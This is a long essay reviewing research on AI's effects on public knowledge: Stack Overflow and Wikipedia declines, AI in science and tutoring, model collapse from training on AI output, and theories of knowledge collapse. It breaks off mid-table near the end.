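Stack Overflow was declining before chatbots arrived. At its peak in the mid-2010s, it received more than 200,000 questions a month. The number then fell gradually for years, apart from a brief rise early in the pandemic. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) present the site as a warning to Wikipedia. They report that monthly questions fell by over 75% after AI coding tools became available, and that by early 2025 they were back at levels last seen around the site's launch in 2008. But that drop includes any decline that would have happened without the tools.

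*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona et al., 2023) compared Stack Overflow with sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and forums for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to those sites in the first months after ChatGPT's release. The remaining posts got about the same vote scores as before, which suggests that the missing ones were not just duplicates or poor questions.

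Answers on Stack Overflow also fell after ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 22% fewer answers than before, and 26% fewer questions with an answer the asker had accepted. The study had no comparison site, so its figures also include some of the decline that was already under way.

*Beyond Code* (2025) summarises research by Burtch and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit. This difference suggests that programmers had not simply lost interest in online forums. People probably go to Reddit partly for company, which is harder for a chatbot to provide than code.

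The comparison with mathematics forums would not work today, because AI is now very good at mathematics. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead projected Stack Overflow's trend from the two years before ChatGPT, and found that by November 2025 the number of questions was about 80% below that projection. A three-year projection is less reliable than a comparison with another site, but a small error in the trend couldn't produce a gap this large. The number of new questions fell for all 30 programming languages in the study, and tended to fall fastest for those with the most questions on record before ChatGPT. This fits with people using AI in place of Stack Overflow, since models have had more text to learn from about popular languages. However, the number of earlier questions accounts for less than a quarter of the differences between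 languages in how fast questions fell.

#### Were the lost questions easy or hard?

Most of the lost questions were easy. Han, Kim and colleagues classified questions about Python, the most popular language on the site, by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from about 15% to 54%.

The share of advanced questions can rise even as their number falls. Suppose the old trend would have brought 100 questions, 33 of them basic and 15 advanced. An 80% fall leaves 20, of which one or two are basic and about 11 are advanced. Advanced questions have fallen by perhaps a quarter, and basic ones have almost vanished. The true loss of advanced questions may be larger, because the 80% is an average over 30 languages and Python's decline was relatively steep.

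The difficulty labels are also uncertain. A language model sorted 54,600 questions by difficulty, and the team checked its labels against questions on which four human annotators had agreed, which were only 124 of the 324 they started with. A separate measure, the number of decision points in the code that people posted, moved in the same direction but rose only 4.9% relative to its earlier trend.

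How much the public has lost depends on what the easy questions were about. The public loses little when a beginner asks a chatbot how to write a loop, because Stack Overflow already explains loops many times over. An easy question about new software is more valuable, because no public answer exists yet. People still seem to ask those questions. The share of Python questions tagged for OpenAI's programming interface, which was new and little discussed before ChatGPT, rose almost nineteenfold. A loss of people who answer questions may be harder to replace. Han, Kim and colleagues point out that beginners in technical fields have usually started with easy problems, and a site with few of them gives a newcomer little to practise on.

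### Wikipedia's readers

Human visits to Wikipedia are falling, and the fall has sped up. People viewed 8% fewer pages in 2025 than in 2024, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli, and in the first five months of 2026 the drop was 11.7%. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the lowest monthly figure since these records began in 2015. Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion page views by bots in 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may bring fewer volunteers and donors.

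The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, compared eight of the encyclopedia's large editions in different languages and found that readership of all eight was below its January 2021 level. It had fallen least in English and most in Spanish and Portuguese.

AI is probably not the only cause. Henner notes that page views across Wikimedia's projects fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users rose by 83%. He calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire" and thinks that younger people have stopped searching and started scrolling. The foundation also mentions social media alongside AI. If they are right, Wikipedia has lost readers because engagement-optimised feeds hold their attention elsewhere. Tarkowski and Valdelli add that a feed designed to keep people on the platform will seldom send them to a source. This is the most plausible way for engagement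 to harm the knowledge commons, but none of them estimates how many visits Wikipedia has lost as a result.

#### A test with AI Overviews

The effect of AI answers is easier to measure. Google began showing American users AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the search results, in May 2024, but did not make them standard in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions. The table gives the average monthly visits per article from search engines.

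| Edition | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Visits to the German articles fell to 89.2% of their earlier level, for reasons, such as the time of year, that presumably affected English readers too. Visits to the English articles fell to 84.3%. That is 94.5% of the German figure, so the English articles lost about 5.5% on top of the general decline. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. The estimated extra loss is roughly 100 million visits a month.

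The effect on people who saw the summaries must have been larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and even there Google showed a summary for only some searches. If American readers accounted for the whole effect, they made about 14% fewer visits from search. This figure is rough because Google extended the summaries to other countries in the following months.

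*What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of referrals. The company has argued that the links in its AI Overviews help people find useful pages. In a two-week experiment with 1,000 users, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, people who saw the summaries clicked on ordinary results much less, and more of their searches ended without a click. But another study they cite found that Reddit communities gained comments after exposure to AI Overviews, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. A source can evidently gain from AI answers if enough of them send readers to it.

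Google also sells advertising in AI Overviews, so it benefits if people stay on its page. But other sites lose visits because the summary answers the question, and a search engine without advertisements that showed the same summaries would cause the same loss.

### Wikipedia's editors

English Wikipedia began losing editors long before readers had chatbots, falling from about 50,000 active editors in 2007 to 30,000 in 2014. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) covers the site from its start in 2001 to July 2025. It reports that edits to articles have fallen by 55% since their peak around 2007, and the number of people making them by 69%. Discussion of the site's policies has fallen by 78%. On most parts of the site, the most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work.

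Henner reports a 37% rise in edits, which seems to contradict this, but he starts from 2016 instead of the peak and apparently counts all of Wikimedia's projects. Over the same period, new registrations fell from 317,000 to 202,000 a month. He also says the encyclopedia "has never been better". A small group of experienced editors can keep quality high for years, so a fall in contributors may not show in the articles until some of that group leave.

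ChatGPT's effect is hard to isolate. Reeves and colleagues compared discussion and policy work with article editing before and after its release. They found an immediate drop in policy work, but hardly any lasting change. However, if ChatGPT had reduced all kinds of editing by the same proportion, they would not have detected it with this comparison. Lyu and colleagues, as summarised by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, provide more direct evidence. Among recently created, popular articles, they found that those most similar to ChatGPT's own output lost more readers than the others, with weaker evidence that people edited them less.

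*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) fitted a model to Wikipedia's growth and estimated that, after ChatGPT's release, the strength of the human contribution fell by about two-thirds while that of AI rose from almost nothing. But the split between people and AI depends on the model's assumptions, because the inputs were monthly counts of new pages, active editors and page views, none of which show who wrote a page.

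AI-made text has done clearer damage in some small languages. Editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli. In September 2025 the administrators of the Greenlandic edition closed it, saying that AI-generated content was harming the language. English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block such content, and it has far more people to enforce its rule. In the smaller editions, the damage comes from text that is easy to generate and too few editors to correct it, and nothing suggests that anyone wrote the articles for clicks.

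On present figures, Tarkowski and Valdelli seem too pessimistic in expecting Wikipedia to follow Stack Overflow's decline unless it acts. Stack Overflow's questions fell about 80% below trend in three years, while Wikipedia's readership is falling by roughly a tenth a year. An encyclopedia article also survives without new questions, although someone still needs to update it.

### More papers, fewer topics

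Scientific output has grown. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao et al., 2024) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Some of this gap probably existed before they used AI, since productive scientists with well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools sooner.

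Collectively, the AI users covered a narrower range of topics. The team measured this using embeddings of the papers, which work like a map with related subjects close together. They compared how wide a region was covered by equal-sized samples of papers with and without AI, since a larger sample would reach further by chance. The region for AI papers was about 4.6% narrower.

That contraction is modest, and measured width depends heavily on the papers at the edges. Two fields could be equally wide even if nearly everyone in one worked on the same problem. But the team also found that researchers building on the same AI study engaged less with one another's work, which suggests many separate follow-ups and less shared debate.

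Hao and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the availability of data. AI tools work best where large datasets exist, so researchers who use them move towards those subjects and away from ones where somebody would first have to collect the data. The study covers several eras of AI, including years before chatbots, and its explanation does not involve engagement or AI answers replacing public ones.

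*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that papers using AI were more novel and more cited in both the short and long term. The two results can both be true, because each paper may combine ideas in a new way while the papers as a group concentrate on the same datasets. Similarly, Doshi and Hauser's writers produced stories that were more novel but also more alike. The benefits depended on how researchers used AI, and the study particularly emphasises the value of adapting it to a field's concepts instead of importing it as a ready-made tool.

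Neither study isolates the effect of chatbots. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) comes closer. It analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, for signs of AI in the writing. After researchers began using language models, their output rose by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background. Researchers in Asia gained most, probably because writing in English had held many of them back.

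The extra papers are harder to judge. More complex prose tended to go with higher quality in papers written without AI, but with lower quality in AI-assisted papers, which supports So and Long's view that polish is no longer a sign of competence. Researchers who adopted language models also cited a wider range of earlier work, including more books and more recent papers that few others had cited. This contrasts with the narrowing in the larger study, although citing varied sources is different from studying varied topics.

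Faster writing adequately explains the rise in output. Universities and funders that count papers give researchers a reason to use the time they save to write more. This is optimisation for the number of papers rather than for engagement, though it carries the usual risk that the number stops reflecting quality.

### Proofs and understanding

Shared knowledge has grown most dramatically in mathematics. In November 2026, AI made possible a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. That month, OpenAI also released AI solutions to two problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. Huiberts (2026) calls them the two big open problems in the field in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Unlike a private chatbot answer, a published proof adds to shared knowledge because anyone can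 check it, teach it and build on it.

Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had objected to how AI companies pursue such results. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026), their declaration, accepts that AI can now solve major problems. It argues that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding, and that treating famous problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. Targeting solved problems is another example of Goodhart's law, like optimising for clicks.

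The objection has some historical support. In the 1840s Ernst Kummer failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in full, but his work on it helped create algebraic number theory, which mathematicians still use. If a machine had given his contemporaries a finished proof, they would have known the theorem was true but might have developed the theory much later.

But understanding can also start with a proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a paper in November 2026 with a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. Professional Go players became better and more original after they studied programs that could beat them. Mathematicians could do the same if they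 have time to digest the proofs and get credit for explaining them, but a company that counts only the problems its model has solved gives them little reason to do that work.

### Learning with an AI tutor

Shared knowledge also has to reach new people, and trials of AI in teaching have had mixed results. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students AI help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed with teachers' help raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam.

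Google DeepMind's study of its own Gemini tutor, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found that Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, about the same as without the tutor. Students seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations at an American university.

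The schools, subjects and tests differ too much for an average result to be meaningful. The Turkish trial is the best evidence of why results differ, because it compared two kinds of AI help in the same schools. A student who gets the answer from a chatbot skips the practice, while one who gets a hint still has to do some of it. The harm in that case comes from the chatbot replacing the student's own effort. A tutor tuned to keep students coming back might increase or reduce that harm, but none of these trials tested one.

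## Does training on AI output make later models narrower or worse?

AI companies take much of their training text from the web. About a quarter of web pages now contain AI-made text, so new language models learn partly from the output of older ones. If this happens repeatedly, models can lose variety and accuracy, which is called model collapse. The severe form needs conditions that AI companies mostly avoid. A milder form, in which models lose rare material while their average performance improves, is harder to rule out. Users' choices could speed up this loss if those choices determine which AI output later models learn from.

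### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose the amount of salt in lentil soup recipes follows a bell curve. A simple model learns from 100 recipes by fitting a curve to them, then generates 100 new recipes from that curve. A second model learns only from those recipes and generates 100 more for a third, and so on.

The usual way to fit the curve, maximum likelihood, picks the average and the variance that make the sample most probable. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it measures how spread out the recipes are. With n recipes per round, it changes on average like this:

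new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

The spread shrinks because the model measures it from the average of its own sample, and the sampled recipes lie slightly closer to that average than to the true one. With a sample of 100 recipes, each round removes 1% of the variance, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds.

Statisticians can correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the variance constant on average. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made the problem famous, proved that the curve still collapses, with the variance falling to zero with probability 1 if the rounds go on for ever. The average stays constant because a few chains of models get much wider curves while nearly all the others narrow. The centre of the curve also drifts at random, so the last model may put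 the same wrong amount of salt in every soup.

Large samples slow this process. With a million recipes per round, 100 rounds would remove only 0.01% of the variance. But rare recipes can still disappear quickly. If one recipe in 10,000 uses dried limes, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and a chain of models trained only on one another's output can't get them back. Shumailov's team calls the loss of rare material early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

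### Church towers and jackrabbits

The team tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it write a continuation of each passage. They trained the next model on these continuations instead of the articles, and repeated the process for nine generations.

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of the next piece of text are. The first model scored 34, equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely pieces. Later models trained on none of the original text scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

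Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled remarks on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Over the generations, the models lost variety, producing more text that the first model would have given a high probability. They also picked up errors, producing more text that the first model would never have written.

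The set-up probably exaggerated the narrowing. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so the training data for later models left out much of what earlier ones could generate. The main test also discarded the original text after one round, which doesn't happen on the web.

### Adding instead of replacing

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each model's output joins the existing data instead of replacing it. They worked out the answer for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's error, the error after n rounds is:

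- **Replacing:** c × n
- **Adding:** c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After 100 rounds, replacing gives an error of 100c and adding gives 1.63c. The error from adding never exceeds c × π²/6, or about 1.64c, no matter how many rounds there are.

The difference comes from how much each new batch counts. In the tenth round, the new batch makes up a tenth of the data, so its random mistakes move the model a tenth as far. The error is a squared distance, so the batch adds only a hundredth of c. These additions shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. Having more data is not enough by itself to limit the error. If each round replaces the old data with a larger batch of purely AI-made data, the error still grows without limit, though more slowly, reaching about 5.2c after 100 rounds.

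Small language models behaved in much the same way. The team trained them on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and then on stories that the models wrote. Replacing the original stories with the models' own raised the loss, and raised it faster at a low temperature, which fits the suspicion about beam search. Adding the models' stories to the originals kept the loss level or lowered it. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the test began with text that was already simple and probably not very varied.

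A limit on error does not guarantee that variety survives. When the team trained image models on photographs of celebrities, adding data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Adding AI output can also leave a model worse than one trained only on real data. The formula allows up to 64% more error, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that models trained on accumulated data do perform worse.

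### Eight meanings of "collapse"

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reported that even 1% AI-made data can be enough for collapse, meaning that larger training sets stop improving the model. More data averages out random mistakes, but if a fixed share of the data is wrong in a consistent way, collecting more of the same mixture never removes that error. This is a limit on improvement, which is very different from a model whose output turns into nonsense. The limit may also be avoidable. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found the same limit in a simple model trained on mixed data, and showed that a two-stage training procedure removes it.

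In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject. Some definitions include any rise in average error, while others require the error to rise without limit. Others are based on vanishing variety, lost rare data or invented material. In one experiment with generated faces, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called that collapse, but Gerstgrasser's team cited the same graph as evidence that adding data prevents collapse.

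Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that the frightening results come mostly from experiments that delete the old data, which nobody does to the internet. They expect that average error won't rise catastrophically but that models will lose some rare data, and they say nobody knows how much or how fast. Schaeffer also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, so he is a party to the dispute. Still, he concedes that some rare data will be lost, which is the point that matters most for culture because that data may include a dialect or a village's soup recipe.

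One of their arguments is weaker than it looks, because it measures the time until only one item survives, and rare items can vanish much sooner. In a simple model of sampling, the number of rounds before that total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data. With about a quadrillion pieces of public text, developers could train trillions of models before reaching it, but something that appears on five web pages could vanish after a single round.

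### When users pick the training data

In the experiments so far, later models learned from whatever earlier ones produced. In practice, people publish the outputs they like and discard the rest. Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures per request, and the user chooses one to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, which other developers can train on.

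Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this repeats. In each round, the model generates several candidates and a user picks one, choosing candidate x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is how much users like it. The next model trains on the picks. If users choose from many candidates, the result is

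new share of x ∝ old share of x × exp(r(x))

Suppose a model writes soup recipes in a plain style and a chatty style equally often, and each round of selection multiplies the odds of the chatty style by 1.1. A user shown one recipe of each kind would pick the chatty one only about 52% of the time. Yet after 10 rounds the odds are 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1, so 72% of recipes are chatty. After 50 rounds they are 117 to 1, or 99%. If selection were among four candidates instead of many, the first round would multiply the odds by only about 1.07, so the chatty style would still come to dominate, but more slowly.

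The formula for repeatedly retraining a model on outputs people pick is almost identical to the one for preference tuning. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of selection have the same effect as tuning once for users' approval with a penalty of β = 1/t for departing from the original model. After 50 rounds, that penalty is only 0.02. If people pick what they would click on, retraining on their picks optimises for clicks, even if nobody builds a reward model or intends to optimise anything.

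Variety survives only among the items that users like best. If two styles tie for first place, both remain in their original ratio, and everything less popular shrinks towards zero. The average user is happier in every round, so satisfaction scores would not reveal the loss of variety.

#### What fresh human data do

Fresh human writing pulls the model back. If a share h of each round's training data comes from people who still use both styles equally, then

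new chatty share = h × 50% + (1 − h) × chatty share after selection

| Fresh human data in each round | Where the chatty share settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 52% |

Even 1% fresh human writing keeps the plain style from disappearing, but keeping the two styles near their original balance takes far more. The calculation also assumes human writers never change their style. If they adopt the chatty style because it does well, or because they have read so much of it, their fresh writing will do less to move the model back toward that balance.

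Ferbach's team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An image classifier stood in for the users, selecting 2,500 of 50,000 pictures in each round. When it favoured aeroplanes, the model produced little else after ten rounds. In another test, the classifier favoured any picture it could classify confidently. The categories still became unequal, because some are easier to recognise. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the pictures still scored higher than at the start.

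#### When tastes change too

Ferbach assumes that users' tastes are fixed, so users at least end up with what they liked best at the start. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let tastes drift towards the model's output. Without outside data, any option can then take over if it begins with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' tastes. By the end, users prefer it because they have seen so much of it. With enough outside data in every round, the model and its users settle on one stable mixture wherever they began.

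*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who deliberately picked bad outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines how even well-meant selection may backfire when several models train on one another's output.

#### How close this is to practice

Training models on AI output selected for engagement is the clearest theoretical route from engagement to lasting loss of variety, but the evidence that it happens at scale is thin. Some companies come close to doing this. Meta used predictions of users' reactions to help choose training examples for its chatbot characters, though it relied mainly on trained annotators. Web text fits the theory less well. Common Crawl archives pages whether or not anyone clicked on them, and most of the growth in AI-made text has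 come from obscure sites. Site owners do choose which drafts to post, but their tastes differ, whereas the theory assumes that everyone selects for the same qualities.

### Filters have tastes as well

AI companies usually check AI output before training on it, and checking can make the later model better instead of worse. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model learned arithmetic from another model's answers. Trained on unchecked answers, it did worse than the model that produced them, even with 50 times as many examples as that model had learned from. It did better than that model when the checking was good enough.

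The improvement has a limit, which depends on the checker. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. Without checks, the digits degenerated. With a checker that rejected bad ones, the final digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on 60,000 real images. The team also proved, for linear regression, that repeated checking pulls the model towards the checker's built-in assumptions. If those are slightly wrong, the early gains stop and may reverse. Making the checker stricter changes how fast the model converges on those assumptions, but not the final result.

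A checker's preferences matter less for arithmetic, where it can be exactly right, than for prose. A checker that approves only one style of prose will improve a weak model for a while, but eventually the model will write only in that style. Checking can fail over time even in mathematics. *Spend Wisely* (2025) found that a model trained on its own filtered solutions improved at first and then got worse when each round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount from round to round made this decline less likely.

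Developers filter human writing in much the same way. Hugging Face's report *FineWeb* describes an attempt to make a more educational version of a large public training set drawn from Common Crawl. Llama 3 rated about half a million pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings removed 92% of the dataset. Stricter cut-offs raised scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but lowered them on two tests of everyday common sense. Such a filter would probably remove a rambling page about a grandmother's soup, even if no other page mentioned dried limes. An AI model's ratings can therefore narrow the training data even if the model wrote none of the text.

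Filters also let some rubbish through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that in 2025 Common Crawl captured 53 pages from *Nepenthes*, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in an endless maze of junk pages. The researchers searched the parts of FineWeb built from two crawls that had captured 36 of these pages, and found one among 443 million documents. But the study also found that such filters do not separate defective text from sound text of the same kind, so a fluent recipe with the wrong cooking time would pass.

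A more direct approach is to detect AI text and give it less weight in training. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, did this with two small models and prevented collapse without knowing in advance which texts were human. Performance improved when the training data included enough human writing. But the method depends on detectors, which would have to keep up with new models.

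#### AI text that developers add on purpose

Removing all AI-made text from the training data would not necessarily produce the best model. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web text, AI-made text and mixtures of the two. With large training sets, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

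AI-written textbooks were riskier than rephrased web pages. Models trained only on the textbooks did notably worse than models trained on plain web text. A mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse, but one with one-third eventually did better. A likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps what its human author knew, whereas a model asked for a textbook chapter has to supply the knowledge itself. The experiment covered only one round of training on AI text, so it can't show how losses build up over repeated rounds. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, also uses rephrasing. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) combines it with lighter filtering because earlier datasets had thrown away 90% of the web text.

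Training on rephrased pages still depends on people writing the originals. Developers can keep old human text indefinitely, but it won't cover a programming library released last month. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes model collapse as partly a problem of copying a world that has since changed, and asks who will produce new knowledge, at what cost, and whether AI will leave them a reason to. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow makes this a practical concern for programming.

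### Rising scores and rare text

Models have kept improving while AI-generated text has spread. By November 2026, AI was solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. This progress is strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless.

In a 2024 test, Hugging Face concluded that AI text in web data did not seem to do drastic harm to models trained on it. It trained 192 models, two on each of 96 snapshots of the web. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", became much more common in the snapshots after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest snapshots did well. Hugging Face left open whether this would hold for much larger training runs, and AI-made text was much rarer in 2024 than it is now.

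None of this settles whether models are losing variety, because most tests of ability measure average performance or check for one correct answer. Suppose 99% of recipes are common and 1% come from small regional traditions, and a model has a loss of 2.0 on both. Its successor has a loss of 1.9 on the common recipes, which is slightly better, and 4.0 on the regional ones, which is much worse. Its average loss is 0.99 × 1.9 + 0.01 × 4.0, or about 1.92, so it scores better overall despite the large decline on regional recipes. Tests of theorem proving are even less informative about variety, because a model needs only one valid proof of each theorem to pass.

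Direct measurements of variety don't settle the question either. Chatbots give very similar answers to the same request, but tuning makes models' answers more alike even without training on AI output. Visokay and colleagues argue that, as AI text spreads, earlier models increasingly shape the style and conventions of newer ones. That is plausible, and a style could spread this way without making a model less accurate. Any loss may also be uneven. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) found that text from one internet domain had little influence on what models generated for another, so recipes could narrow while legal writing stayed the same.

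A better test would be to train two base models on equal amounts of web text, one on text from 2021 and the other on text from 2026, with the same filters and no further tuning. Researchers could then compare how varied the models' writing is and how well each predicts rare human texts that neither has seen, such as a village cookbook. Because human writing has also changed since 2021, they should train a third model on only the 2026 pages that detectors classify as human-written. Hugging Face's experiment came close to this design, but it scored the models on standard benchmarks instead.

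## What do theories of the long run predict?

A language model trained on other models' output can lose rare material because it has no control over its training data. The mathematics of retraining does not carry over directly to people, because they choose what they learn from. Several theories predict what people will choose once AI is cheap and good, and what they will know decades later as a result.

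ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody has yet spent a whole career with a chatbot. A formal theory can't replace decades of evidence, but researchers can use one to check whether a feared result follows from the reasons people give for it. For example, if people put less effort into learning, whether knowledge disappears or only dips depends on how sharply they cut back. Researchers can use a theory to work out how large a cutback would make knowledge disappear, and therefore what to measure.

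### Cheap summaries and rare knowledge

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. Their beliefs about what is worth looking for matter because an archive goes unused if everyone thinks it holds nothing of value.

His simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. A bell-shaped curve stands for everything there is to know, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge at the edges. In each round, each person has three options:

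- pay full price for a sample from the whole curve, for example by reading a book
- pay less for an AI sample, which comes only from the middle
- learn nothing.

In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is over 40% of the curve. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample brings public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they judge each source by what it earned before. Every ten rounds, a new generation takes existing public knowledge to be all there is.

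Peterson measured the final distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. He reports that these discounts put public knowledge 2.3 and 3.2 times further from the truth. The 2.3 is about right, allowing for rounding, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09, not 3.2 times.

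People in the simulation can prevent much of this damage. Rare knowledge is worth more when the public lacks it, so those who notice will pay full price for it. The faster people updated their estimates of each source's value, the less public knowledge narrowed, and quick updating could make up for a larger discount on AI content. Without new generations, some rare knowledge was still lost, but the loss did not keep growing. The effect was minimal when the AI left out only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the mean.

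The result therefore depends on how much AI leaves out, which Peterson had to assume. He also asked several chatbots what philosophers say human well-being depends on, and scored how evenly the answers covered different thinkers and traditions. A score of 1 meant that all came up equally often. The average was 0.55, and adding the word "diverse" to the request did not raise it. Asking about a particular region, such as the Islamic world, raised it to 0.86. The chatbots could supply the rarer names, but only to someone who already knew which region to ask about. This gives some support to the part of the model in which a new generation takes the usual answer to be complete.

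People can also pass on the narrowing in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article herself. AI detectors would not flag the article, although its list came from the chatbot. The paper adds that writers who all rely on Google's top results cause similar narrowing, but that AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

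If Peterson is right, people should use rare sources less as AI answers become easier to get. But scientists who adopted language models cited more books and more little-cited papers. Scientists, like the people in Peterson's simulation, are rewarded for finding something new. Someone looking for a soup recipe for tonight has much less reason to look beyond the first answer, so a fairer test would follow ordinary readers.

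### Good advice and lost learning

In Peterson's model, AI does harm because it leaves things out. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how AI could also do harm by giving excellent advice.

A cook needs general knowledge, such as how lentils behave, and specific knowledge, such as how hard her own tap water is. She learns both by experimenting. The specific knowledge helps only her, but a little of the general knowledge reaches other cooks. Nobody pays her for helping them, so she ignores that benefit when she decides how much to experiment. If an AI tells her exactly how long to simmer tonight's pot, she loses her main reason to experiment, and other cooks lose what they would have learned from her.

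General knowledge also goes out of date, as growers bring in new lentils and shops sell new pans. Apart from a constant, the model's rule is

1/X′ = 1/(X + I × e) + Σ²

- X is general knowledge now, and X′ is general knowledge in the next period. Higher values mean smaller errors.
- e is the effort each person puts into learning.
- I is the number of people who pool what they learn.
- Σ² is how fast the world changes.

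People choose their effort, e, by weighing its cost against the benefit to themselves. They benefit from specific knowledge only if they also have general knowledge. The table shows where the model settles when AI precision is 0, 2 and 5, with Σ² = 0.1, I = 10 and an effort cost of e²/2. All these values are illustrative.

| AI advice | Learning effort | Right about lentils in general | Right about her own kitchen | Right about both |
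|---|---|---|---|---|
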